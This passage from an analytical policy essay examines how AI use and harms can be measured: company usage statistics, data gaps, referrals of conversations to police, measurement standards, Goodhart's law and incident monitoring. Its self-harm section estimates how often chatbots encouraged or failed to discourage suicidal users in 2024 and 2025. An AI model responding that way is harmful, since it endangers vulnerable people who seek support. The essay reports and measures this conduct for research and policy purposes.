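For the same quarter, OpenAI reported that the global adoption gap was narrowing, while Microsoft reported that the gap between North and South was widening. Both could be right. If use rises from 10% to 12% of people in a poor country and from 28% to 31% in a rich one, it grows faster in the poor country (20% against 11%), but the gap widens from 18 to 19 percentage points. OpenAI's ranking also counts messages to one chatbot, whereas Microsoft counts people who use any of several products. A government asking whether poorer countries are catching up could therefore find support for either answer.

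### Why nobody can add the figures together

The share of use that is for work is harder to compare than it looks. All three companies publish relevant data, but their units and categories differ.

| Company | What it counts | Categories | Result | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations | Work, personal, coursework | Personal use about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, spring 2026 | Requests that reach Claude through other companies' clouds |
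| OpenAI | Messages | Work, non-work | 27% work, June 2025 | Enterprise accounts and Codex |
| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64 | None by purpose | 18.8% used generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | AI features inside other software |

A person might spend the morning on one work conversation of 20 messages and the evening asking ten separate one-message questions about cooking. Work makes up 67% of this person's use if we count messages, but 9% if we count conversations. If we count people, this is one person who uses AI at work. Student essays add another complication, because Anthropic has a separate category for them but OpenAI's two-way split does not.

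Shares can also mislead without totals. Gizmodo reported on a study by OpenAI and academic economists in which work fell from about 47% of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The number of work messages grew steadily even though work's share fell, as ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* notes, because personal messages grew faster.

Combining two companies' usage shares requires their total usage, even if both companies use the same unit. If one company has a billion conversations, 30% of them for work, and another has 50 million, 60% of them for work, the combined share is about 31%, while a simple average would give 45%. Companies often treat these totals as commercially sensitive. Somebody would also have to estimate how many people use both products, which neither company can see.

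### What the companies promised in New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first commitment is to publish anonymised, aggregated insights into how people use their systems, so that policymakers can understand the effects of AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI among the signatories, and says the data are to cover jobs and skills. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that other Indian developers, including Soket, also joined.

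Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal since then. OpenAI added the country data in August and extended its Signals series in October. Anthropic published its June index, gave outside researchers access to aggregate data, and in November released *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions. But both companies were already publishing such data before the summit, so the promise probably explains little of this. "Insights" is also vague enough that a company could keep its promise with a single blog post, which would be much less useful to an observing system than a monthly series in fixed categories.

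### What usage data leave out

Companies often publish the least data on the uses that matter most for monitoring. In the hiring example, the employer's software sends the applicant's CV to a model through an API (a channel that lets other software send requests to the model), under a business contract that probably promises confidentiality. OpenAI's individual data exclude enterprise accounts, and Anthropic gave its outside researchers no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Anthropic's own index includes API requests, but only those sent directly to Anthropic.

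Open-weight models leave a larger gap, although its size depends on where people run them. If a firm runs a downloaded model on rented cloud servers, the cloud provider still knows that its machines are being used and could in principle report how much. When people run models on their own hardware, there is no cloud provider to report their usage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, say that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models and are implicated in many incidents of misuse.

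This gap can bias trends as well as totals. Suppose an AI company closes 1,000 accounts for trying to produce sexualised images of real people, and 800 of those users download an open-weight model and continue trying. The company's misuse count falls sharply, but the harm hardly changes. Household surveys could ask whether people run models on their own computers, but someone using one for a crime is unlikely to say so. Bengio and colleagues call for research on tools to trace harmful models after release. Incident reports from victims may be better evidence of this part of AI use than any company's records.

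Another limit is that usage logs do not record the effects of use. A log can show that somebody asked Claude to improve a job application, but not whether the person got an interview. Anthropic's survey did ask about effects, and 68% of respondents said they learn more with AI. People who delegated more reported learning just as often. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and do not rule out that skills are eroding.

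Finally, the companies decide what to publish. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, raises this objection in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations. Anyone can use such collections to study their own questions, but like WildChat, they may over-represent certain kinds of use.

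### Powers, audits and outside researchers

Supporters of usage data can answer several of these objections without claiming that the current releases are good enough. One answer is to require the data by law. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to submit specific data through binding surveys, and Stein and colleagues suggest it as a model. An office with this power could ask every large provider for the same monthly table of conversations, accounts and purposes, then publish totals while keeping each company's figures confidential, as statistical offices already do with sales and wages. This would deal with selective release and mismatched units. It would not cover models run on private hardware, and an office might struggle to enforce the duty against a provider with no business in its country.

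Companies also mostly study their own questions, a problem that outside researchers can address. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) recommended that companies pilot data-sharing programmes with researchers and let users donate their own records. In 2026 Anthropic let a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and the evaluation organisation METR design studies of Claude use. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

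The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. METR is studying how much time AI saves programmers by comparing how long their tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. The study tries to measure an effect from usage data, although it relies on a model's estimates. METR checked such estimates against known completion times from an earlier study and found that they were correlated.

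The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But Anthropic chose the three groups, all of which it already knew, and had the final say on which data they received. It removed or redacted less than 5% of the clusters in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic calls the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and has not yet decided whether it can expand it.

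An audit of accuracy would probably add more than another study. The Imperial team tested whether the data exposed anyone, but didn't test whether the categories were right. An auditor with permission to read a random sample of conversations on the company's own machines could publish the error rates for each category without releasing anything else. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can tell which column of the invented table describes the real world.

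### Counting conversations and reporting people

Some users will object to all of this because they don't want anyone analysing their conversations. The objection is stronger now that companies sometimes pass conversations to the police. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and the police arrested her for making written threats. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. Eight months later the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

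Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified*, describe both cases. They use the term *proactive referral* for a company reporting a private conversation to the authorities without being asked. Answering a warrant or alerting a parent or crisis line doesn't count. They drew up eight criteria for when a referral is justified, based partly on the rules that allow therapists to break confidentiality. For example, a referral always requires a risk of serious harm and a judgement grounded in facts. It should also involve an identifiable target, unless the company has announced a narrow exception in advance.

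Three evaluators then applied the criteria to 27 public documents from six major American AI companies. No company explained whether its broad provisions on sharing data or its narrower safety notices take precedence. None disclosed the specific facts that would trigger a referral, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. The companies' internal rules, which the study does not cover, may well be more precise, but users can only go by the public documents.

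A referral has to identify someone, whereas the compilers of aggregate statistics try to make it impossible to trace a figure back to a person. A statistical office would learn how many users had mentioned violence without needing their names. Still, both begin with software reading private conversations, and users cannot check where the results go. If people come to believe that confiding in a chatbot could lead to a police visit, some may stop mentioning suicidal or violent thoughts or switch to a model on their own computer, which would improve the weekly figures without making anyone better off.

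A monitoring system that relied on usage data would therefore need a rule that no record collected for statistics can be used against the person it concerns, much as census offices promise. Companies would still make referrals, but through a separate process with its own published criteria. Cheon and colleagues cite legal research that found that the number of referrals and their error rates are largely undisclosed. A company could publish how many conversations its systems flagged in a year, how many its staff read and how many it referred, without revealing who wrote them.

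## The case against one global standard

Whichever starting point is chosen, someone will have to write common definitions before results from different countries can be added up. Some people think a single global set of definitions would be a mistake, even if every company and government willingly supplied its data.

### Temperature has a unit, but learning does not

Climate scientists have an agreed unit for temperature, but many of the effects of AI that people care about most, such as those on children's learning or adults' autonomy, have no unit. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) describes a similar divide within economics, where there is broad agreement on what a price or an employment figure means, but measures of trust or the quality of institutions are far more contested. People have to construct such measures, and two societies could do so differently without either making a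 mistake.

Psychologists call the attribute a test is meant to measure a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the scores as a measure of that attribute. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the two main threats to construct validity are that the test may leave out part of the construct and that the scores may depend on something else.

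*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some of them used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface while they practised mathematics, and their grades on the practice problems were 48% better than those of students without it. When the researchers took GPT-4 away, the same students did 17% worse than those who had never had it.

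A ministry that treated the practice grades as a measure of learning would have a construct validity problem, because the grades depended partly on GPT-4. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a review of 69 studies for the same mistake. The review set out to examine learning but reported a large gain in "academic performance", which they think probably reflects immediate success at the task.

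But suppose a country decides that mathematics now means solving problems with the tools that adults use at work. The practice grades then measure mathematical ability better than the unaided exam, which leaves out the use of those tools. AI helped these students under this definition and harmed them under the other, and more data would not settle which definition is right.

A global standard could avoid the dispute by specifying narrower quantities. A panel could list "score on an unaided test a week after studying" and "score with AI available" as separate variables, and each country could decide which to call learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, show that the first is practical to measure, at least on a small scale. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing,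 and write an essay about it. Only some were allowed to use AI, and all then took tests without it. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later.

The opposite happened to the high-school students, even though both experiments tested students without AI, so the definition can't explain the whole difference. The rest may come from the students' age, the subject or how they used AI, since the undergraduates who had AI write for them lost their advantage by the second session. To find such differences, a monitor would need comparable tests.

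This answer works less well for autonomy, which has no equivalent of the unaided exam. A panel could count how often people overrule an AI system's recommendation, but somebody who follows good advice hasn't lost any autonomy. It would probably be better to leave autonomy off a global list for now and let countries try their own measures. Users of the list would then need to remember that it gives an incomplete picture of what AI does to people.

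### Chatbot users after the arrival of agents

Variables chosen for monitoring AI can go out of date in a way that rainfall does not. A panel choosing them in 2023 would very likely have included the number of people who use chatbots, and that series could by now be tracking a shrinking part of what AI does. The usual reply is to define variables by what the AI does, not by product, and to revise the list on a fixed schedule.

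*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) has data that can test this reply. They come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's token consumption. The paper counts tokens as *agentic* if the model's response ends with a call to an outside tool, for example to run code or search a database. Agentic tokens rose from 8.5% of the total in September 2025 to 21.5% in December and 76.8% in September 2026.

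A count of users would have shown little of the activity of Codex, OpenAI's agent. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports on a study by OpenAI and three universities, in which fewer than 1% of individual customers had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens for individuals. At outside organisations, about 17% of active users used it, and it produced 63% of the output.

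The distinction may also matter for jobs. Borri and colleagues estimated each listed American company's exposure to agents from how its share price moved with the growth in agentic tokens. Companies with an exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict slower growth once they had accounted for agents. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, and slower growth in advertisements need not mean fewer jobs. Still, a monitor that recorded only total AI use could have missed the pattern.

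A variable defined by function would have done much better. "Share of tokens in responses that call an outside tool" means the same thing today as it did in January 2025, when the figure was 0.3%. But there is more than one sensible way to define the function. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates tools that change something from tools that only look something up, and finds that the first kind rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The OpenRouter data counts a model that calls a search tool as agentic, even though the tool only looks something up.

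The unit of measurement also matters. In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks used about two-thirds of the tokens. Each of these requests used five to six times as many tokens as other requests, so they made up only about a quarter of all requests. These tasks therefore dominate a count of tokens, but not a count of requests or people.

The standard would need frequent revision. The agentic share rose ninefold in a year, so a panel that met every five years could miss a change of this size entirely. A panel that met annually could add a new variable while continuing to collect the old one. The number of chatbot users would still be worth collecting because, as Axios notes, most people who use AI still chat with it. That number measures access reasonably well but is a poor guide to how much work people delegate to AI.

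Some measures tied to a product will fail to capture even access. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between late 2024 and late 2025, while traffic to its website grew only about 1.5 times, possibly because people were reaching ChatGPT in other ways.

### What happens once a figure has consequences

Once a figure affects someone's reputation, income or legal position, that person has a reason to improve the figure itself, and it may stop measuring what it used to. Economists call this Goodhart's law. An employer, for example, may gain a great deal by improving a published figure about its hiring, whereas nobody gains much by making a thermometer read low.

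Suppose a regulator publishes the share of hiring decisions that each employer's software makes without human review, and newspapers rank employers by this figure. One employer makes 10,000 decisions a year, 8,000 of them automatically, so its figure is 80%. The easiest way to lower it is to have somebody click "approve" on each of the 8,000 decisions, which takes less than seven hours at three seconds a click. The published figure falls to zero, but every applicant gets the same answer as before. Governments can respond to rankings in much the same way, as they did to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking.

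*Rotation*, or changing the questions regularly, works best for tests. AI models can memorise published answers, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that evaluators increasingly keep their test data private for this reason. A school test could replace most of its questions each year but keep a few secret ones, so that statisticians can still measure the trend. Rotation would do nothing about the clicking, because the employer has to know what the regulator is counting in order to report it.

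An audit that only checked the total against the logs would catch an employer that invented its figure, but it would miss this employer because someone did click 8,000 times. The auditor would also have to check how long each review took against a minimum time, and employers would soon learn to meet that minimum too.

Multiple measures make cheating more expensive. If the regulator also published the median time per review and the share of recommendations that reviewers overruled, the employer would have to pay someone to sit in front of each CV and sometimes disagree with the recommendation. At some point it becomes cheaper to review the applications properly. A survey of applicants would also help, because the employer doesn't supply the answers. But much of this protection disappears if somebody averages the measures into one score, since an employer can then offset a poor result on a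 hard measure by doing well on an easy one.

These remedies reduce the problem without solving it, and a worldwide standard could make it worse by giving everyone the same target. But companies already choose which figures to publish. *AI metrics* notes that everyone picks the metric that flatters them, as when Apple talked about the number of apps in its store while Google talked about total Android activations. A fixed list would at least take away that choice. Keeping the figures out of league tables would also help, since a company or country that gains nothing from a good figure has less reason to fake one.

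### Who writes the definitions

A few rich countries and companies would probably dominate any panel set up now to write a global standard. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It also reports that research on AI's effects is concentrated in high-income, English-language settings. Definitions written in those settings could miss harm elsewhere. For example, the UN panel notes that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language. If a standard defined AI fraud in terms of bank cards and emails, East Africa could appear to have hardly any.

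The Global Index on Responsible AI, published by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, is an attempt to gather evidence more widely. Its 2026 edition covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a worldwide network of more than 160 people did the work. Researchers in each country searched in the national languages for laws, government programmes and civil-society projects, and archived the sources. A regional or national supervisor checked each submission, a second reviewer assessed it independently, and a central team compared the results across countries. The network assessed 68,138 data points from November 2023 to September 2025. Governments had no say in whether their country was included.

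The index has 38 indicators. Seventeen cover government policy, five cover civil society's involvement, and fifteen cover background conditions such as the rule of law. The remaining indicator is a penalty for governments that have used AI in unacceptable ways. Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not measure AI's real-world impacts or whether the policies work.

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, found evidence in only 55% of cases that governments were implementing their AI frameworks, and in 45% of cases in the global South. Only 18% of countries require their government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses. A monitoring body trying to count automated decisions on welfare benefits would therefore have no public register to start from in most countries.

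The scoring also gives governments an incentive to write guidelines, although there is no evidence that they do so to collect points. A government can earn up to 22 points on each policy indicator, 16 for its framework documents and 6 for its programmes. A non-binding guideline starts at 7 points, whereas three programmes without any framework earn 6. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation warns of a related danger, that recognition of a problem "begins to stand in for remedy". Some 126 of the 135 governments have made a commitment of some kind, yet the average score is about 35 out of 100.

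The index is encouraging as an alternative to a standard written in Brussels or Washington because it shows that local researchers can gather comparable evidence in countries where no statistical office surveys AI. But those researchers relied on the public documents that laws and programmes leave. Effects on pay or learning mostly leave no such documents, so a similar network would need surveys or access to the records of employers and schools to study them. Public documents are also easier to find in some countries than in others. The index penalises documented misuse, so a country with a free press may lose points for misuse that a more secretive government would have hidden.

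Moving the work to South Africa also didn't remove the influence of rich countries. The questionnaires were in English, the categories of unacceptable AI drew on the EU's AI Act, and most of the acknowledged funding came from Canadian and British public bodies. Adams and colleagues want countries in the global South to negotiate global standards instead of importing them. That is a good reason to give those countries seats on the panel and to test each definition there before adopting it, but a weaker reason to have no standard, because AI companies would then keep defining the categories by default.

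### Surveillance and delay

Monitoring AI requires information about the people who use it, and some governments would misuse that information. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 of the 135 governments had used AI in unacceptable ways, a category that includes biometric surveillance and social scoring. If a treaty required AI companies to send detailed usage records to every government, some of these governments would presumably receive them.

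The records of individual conversations should therefore stay where they are, and a global standard should require only totals. Even totals can be dangerous. A monthly count, by district and language, of people who ask a chatbot about protests would be useful to a secret police force even without names. The standard would need to set a minimum group size and ban breaking down sensitive topics by small areas. These rules would make it harder to study how AI affects local politics, but the added protection seems worth it.

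Monitoring could also give governments an excuse to do nothing until the results are in. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. Waiting is especially risky with AI. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

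Annual surveys may be too slow to inform laws on AI. Statisticians may need three rounds, spanning two years, to tell a trend from noise. Researchers may need another year to establish the cause, and a parliament two more to pass a law. The whole process could take five years, whereas agents came to account for most of OpenRouter's tokens in one year.

It follows that monitoring should start early, and that governments shouldn't wait for conclusive data before acting against severe or irreversible harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) similarly rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe.

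This does not mean that every feared harm justifies a restriction. Early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, according to an international scientific report quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The DeepMind researchers would defer some risks until more evidence is available. That seems reasonable for slow, reversible harms, provided that someone is collecting the evidence.

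A government that acts early still needs monitoring, because it is more likely to make mistakes and so has more need of data to correct them. For example, it could require, for two years only, that a person read every CV that software rejects, and decide in advance what change in interview rates would justify keeping the rule. Casper and colleagues also want more evidence, and argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks.

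### Several systems joined by conversion tables

The main alternative to a single standard is a set of regional or sectoral systems, each with its own definitions, that statisticians link afterwards. The International Comparison Program, which compares what money buys in different countries, has worked roughly this way for years. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* reports that 176 economies took part in the 2021 round.

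Each region has its own list of goods and services, so that statisticians price what people there buy. Statisticians in every region also price a shorter global list. The regional agencies first compare prices within their own regions. The World Bank then uses the prices of items on the global list to calculate a linking factor between regions, and multiplies each country's regional result by it. This preserves the regional comparisons, so if Kenya's economy is twice the size of a neighbour's in the African results, it is also twice the size in the global ones.

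An alternative is to link two regions through one country that belongs to both. The programme used to connect a group of former Soviet states to the rest of the world through Russia. In *Linking the Regions of ICP*, Dikhanov, of the World Bank, warns that any problems with the bridge country's data spread to its whole region. The 2021 round used the global list for these states instead. The World Bank's *Update on the ICP 2021 and 2024 Cycles* puts the effect of this change on other regions' results at 0.3% to 0.5% of GDP, so the old link had evidently worked fairly well.

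School tests are a closer parallel to AI, because learning cannot be observed directly. Montoya and Sandoval-Hernandez (2022), in *Rosetta Stone*, describe tables that convert scores from two regional tests, one in Latin America and one in French-speaking Africa, into a likely range on the main international tests. The conversion often changes the results considerably, mostly raising the share of pupils who reach the minimum level in Latin America and lowering it in Africa. One possible reason is that the Latin American test sets the minimum at interpreting figurative language, while the African test sets it at understanding the literal meaning of a short passage.

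With a conversion table, both regions can keep a minimum that suits their schools, and a ministry can still see roughly where its pupils stand internationally. But the IEA, which runs the international tests, based the African table on three countries and intended it for every country that takes the regional test. If the two tests relate differently in another country, its converted results will be wrong.

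That risk is greater for AI. The US Census Bureau's change of wording affected some industries much more than others, so a table converting old answers into new ones would need a separate row for each industry. Statisticians would also have to update the table as firms found new uses for AI. To link the American and European surveys, they would need a sample of firms in both places to answer both questionnaires every year or two.

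Linked systems are the better choice where good regional or sectoral series already exist and a new standard would break them, as with official surveys of firms. They also suit fields where people have good reasons to define things differently, such as education, or where a measure designed for hospitals would be of little use to a recruitment office. In each case, enough people or firms must be able to answer under both systems for analysts to check the conversion between them. Linked systems still need a small common standard, just as the price programme needs its global list.

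A single standard is better where nobody has started measuring, because agreeing on a question is easier than converting the answers later. It is also better for harm that crosses borders. If one faulty model update misleads doctors in France and Brazil, investigators can connect the cases only if both countries recorded the model version, because converting the data later cannot recover information that was never recorded.

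## Whether monitoring can tell more harm from more use

Wherever monitoring starts, people will want to use it to find out whether AI is becoming more harmful or just more common. A count of incidents can't answer that, because it is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The table applies this identity to invented figures for hiring software. Recorded complaints double from 100 to 200 in every version of the second year.

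| | Applications scored | Harm rate | Harmful decisions | Reporting rate | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Year 2, more use | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, riskier product | 1 million | 2 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, more reporting | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Year 2, all three change | 2 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

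If the product has become riskier, the vendor has something to fix. But the count can also rise without anything getting worse, simply because people report more, perhaps after a newspaper told applicants where to complain. In the last row, the count doubles even though the product is twice as safe as before.

Exposure data help, but dividing recorded incidents by exposure gives the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate. An unknown reporting rate matters little for tracking changes in harm as long as it stays the same. Whether people report 5% of harms or 50%, reports double when harm doubles. But the reporting rate can change suddenly. When the EU's duty to report serious incidents takes effect for hiring software in December 2027, recorded incidents will presumably jump even if no vendor changes its software.

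Epidemiologists sometimes compare two lists of cases to estimate how many they have missed. If one list has 100 AI incidents, another has 80, and 20 are on both, then the first list includes a quarter of the incidents on the second. If it also includes a quarter of all incidents, the true total is about 400. This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely heavily on news, so they would overlap too much and the estimated total would be too low. A list from the news and another from court or hospital records would work better.

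### Checking news-based records against compulsory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test incident records, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the California reports listed up to 22 collisions.

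The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. One series therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Shifting the series by up to six months, to allow for news lagging behind events, did not produce a significant correlation either.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no recorded incidents through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated, separately for each series. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved: (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. Perfect agreement would score 1 and pure chance 0. (The paper counts 85 months in a period that spans 74, so the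 percentages may be slightly off.)

The test was harsher than these figures suggest, because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months and the Californian series was never in the no-incident phase. Those months could never match, so kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4. The sources also record different events, since companies must report minor scrapes that no journalist would cover. The database might follow serious crashes fairly well, and a comparison limited to collisions with injuries would have shown whether it does. Even so, nobody could have used the database to tell when collisions in general were increasing.

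Accounting for mileage did not settle whether self-driving cars had become safer. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. But the p-value was 0.274, so if the rate had no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues take the result as a sign that growth in driving, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents, but the data are also compatible with an unchanged rate. Because the incidents came from the news, even a real fall in the recorded rate could mean that journalists had lost interest in self-driving cars.

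Compulsory reports make it easier to tell more harm from more use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses crash reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

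The mileage for 2025 is the weak point, because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator. They had two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and used the average. The rate for 2025 would be about 4.4 with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher, so it falls either way. National mileage reports like California's would remove this uncertainty, but a regulator would also need mileage by type of road to tell whether the cars had improved or had merely expanded onto easier roads.

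Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret incident data together with their knowledge of the industry. To demonstrate this, they pick out three turning points from the database's Californian reports: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the first for its rival Cruise in 2022, and the 2023 crash after which Cruise left the market. These choices are sensible, but they are weak evidence that the method works, because anyone who follows the industry already knew about these events. A better test would give several panels the incident reports for an unfamiliar technology and score their judgements against compulsory records they had not seen.

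### Chatbots and self-harm

Nobody has compulsory records for most uses of AI, so Mengesha and colleagues also show what an analyst can do with fragmentary public data. They begin by asking in how many conversations where American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. They count such a response as the harm, whether or not anybody was hurt afterwards.

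The AI Incident Database was little use for counting cases. It had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but software that estimated how many cases each record covered put the totals at two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two records caused nearly all of that increase. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so a single company's disclosure could make recorded harm appear to rise sharply.

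Mengesha and colleagues instead built their estimates from a chain of assumptions:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, with steady growth in between.
2. About 18% of these users were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from over 75% to about 60%, shows how many people used any chatbot. This gives 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
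4. In any week, 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share is the same for every chatbot in both years.
5. Chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% in August and September, and in 8% from October.

The result is about 4 million relevant conversations with 2.4 million bad responses in 2024, and 12 million with 4 million bad responses in 2025. The harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, a relative drop of 44%, while the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds.

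The annual totals don't show the fall in bad responses during 2025. On the same assumptions, bad responses peaked at roughly 640,000 in July and fell to about 120,000 a month by the last quarter, well below the 2024 monthly average of 200,000. Someone who read only the annual figures in January 2026 would have thought the problem was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a reversal within a period.

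### How much depends on OpenAI's tests

The harm rate falls only because the assumed share of bad responses falls. The number of users and the 0.15% appear in both the harm and the exposure, so they affect the totals but cancel out of the rate. Mengesha and colleagues take the shares of bad responses from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and apply them to every other chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses in OpenAI's suicide-related tests rose from 77% to 91%, which closely matches the last two steps.

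OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 documentation that it built these mental-health tests around cases its models still handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The true rate in 2024 was therefore probably well below 60%. The trend could still be right if ordinary conversations improved as much as the difficult ones, but nobody outside the company can check.

Another measurement suggests a smaller improvement. KRIS TV reports that clinicians reviewing difficult cases found 52% fewer problematic answers from the updated model than from its predecessor, GPT-4o. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues use imply a drop of 87%. If the clinicians' figure applied to every conversation from August 2025, the annual harm rate would have fallen by about 29% instead of 44%.

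For a much better estimate, every large provider would need to draw a random sample of real conversations each month and have clinicians grade the responses, using the same rules for old and new models. The clinicians would also need to grade some conversations from the same user together. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across many messages and become clear only over time, so a response may look harmless to a clinician who hasn't read the user's messages from the previous week.

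### Four trajectories and a refusal to answer

Mengesha and colleagues combine the trends in exposure and in the harm rate into four classes, each with its own response.

| Class | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently, and possibly regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
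| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue with what seems to work |

If the evidence is too poor for either trend, the case is *unclassifiable*. The self-harm case is classified as "mitigating", even though bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. A minister who saw only the label could easily think that fewer people were at risk.

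To express how sure they are, Mengesha and colleagues gave each of the four estimates a margin of error. They judged that the true harm figures were probably between half and double their estimates, and the true exposure figures probably within a factor of 1.5. They then drew thousands of random values from these ranges and classified each draw. After a further deduction for doubt about the direction of the trends, they put the probabilities at 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

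These percentages are only as reliable as the margins, which are rough personal judgements. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the rate, so the simulation exaggerates that source of uncertainty. The important uncertainty is in the shares of bad responses. If the same formula uses the clinicians' smaller improvement, "unclassifiable" becomes the most likely result, at about 55%, and "mitigating" falls to 33%. The classification therefore depends heavily on which of OpenAI's published measures an analyst chooses.

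Deliberate misuse was even harder to assess, because exposure to a scam is the number of attempts, and criminals don't declare them and targets rarely report the ones that fail. For investment scams that use deepfakes, the closest data were complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report counted the complaints that mentioned AI, about 4,400. Older surveys suggest that under 5% of fraud victims complain to a public body or consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues thought that attempts had probably grown faster than losses, but declined to classify the case.

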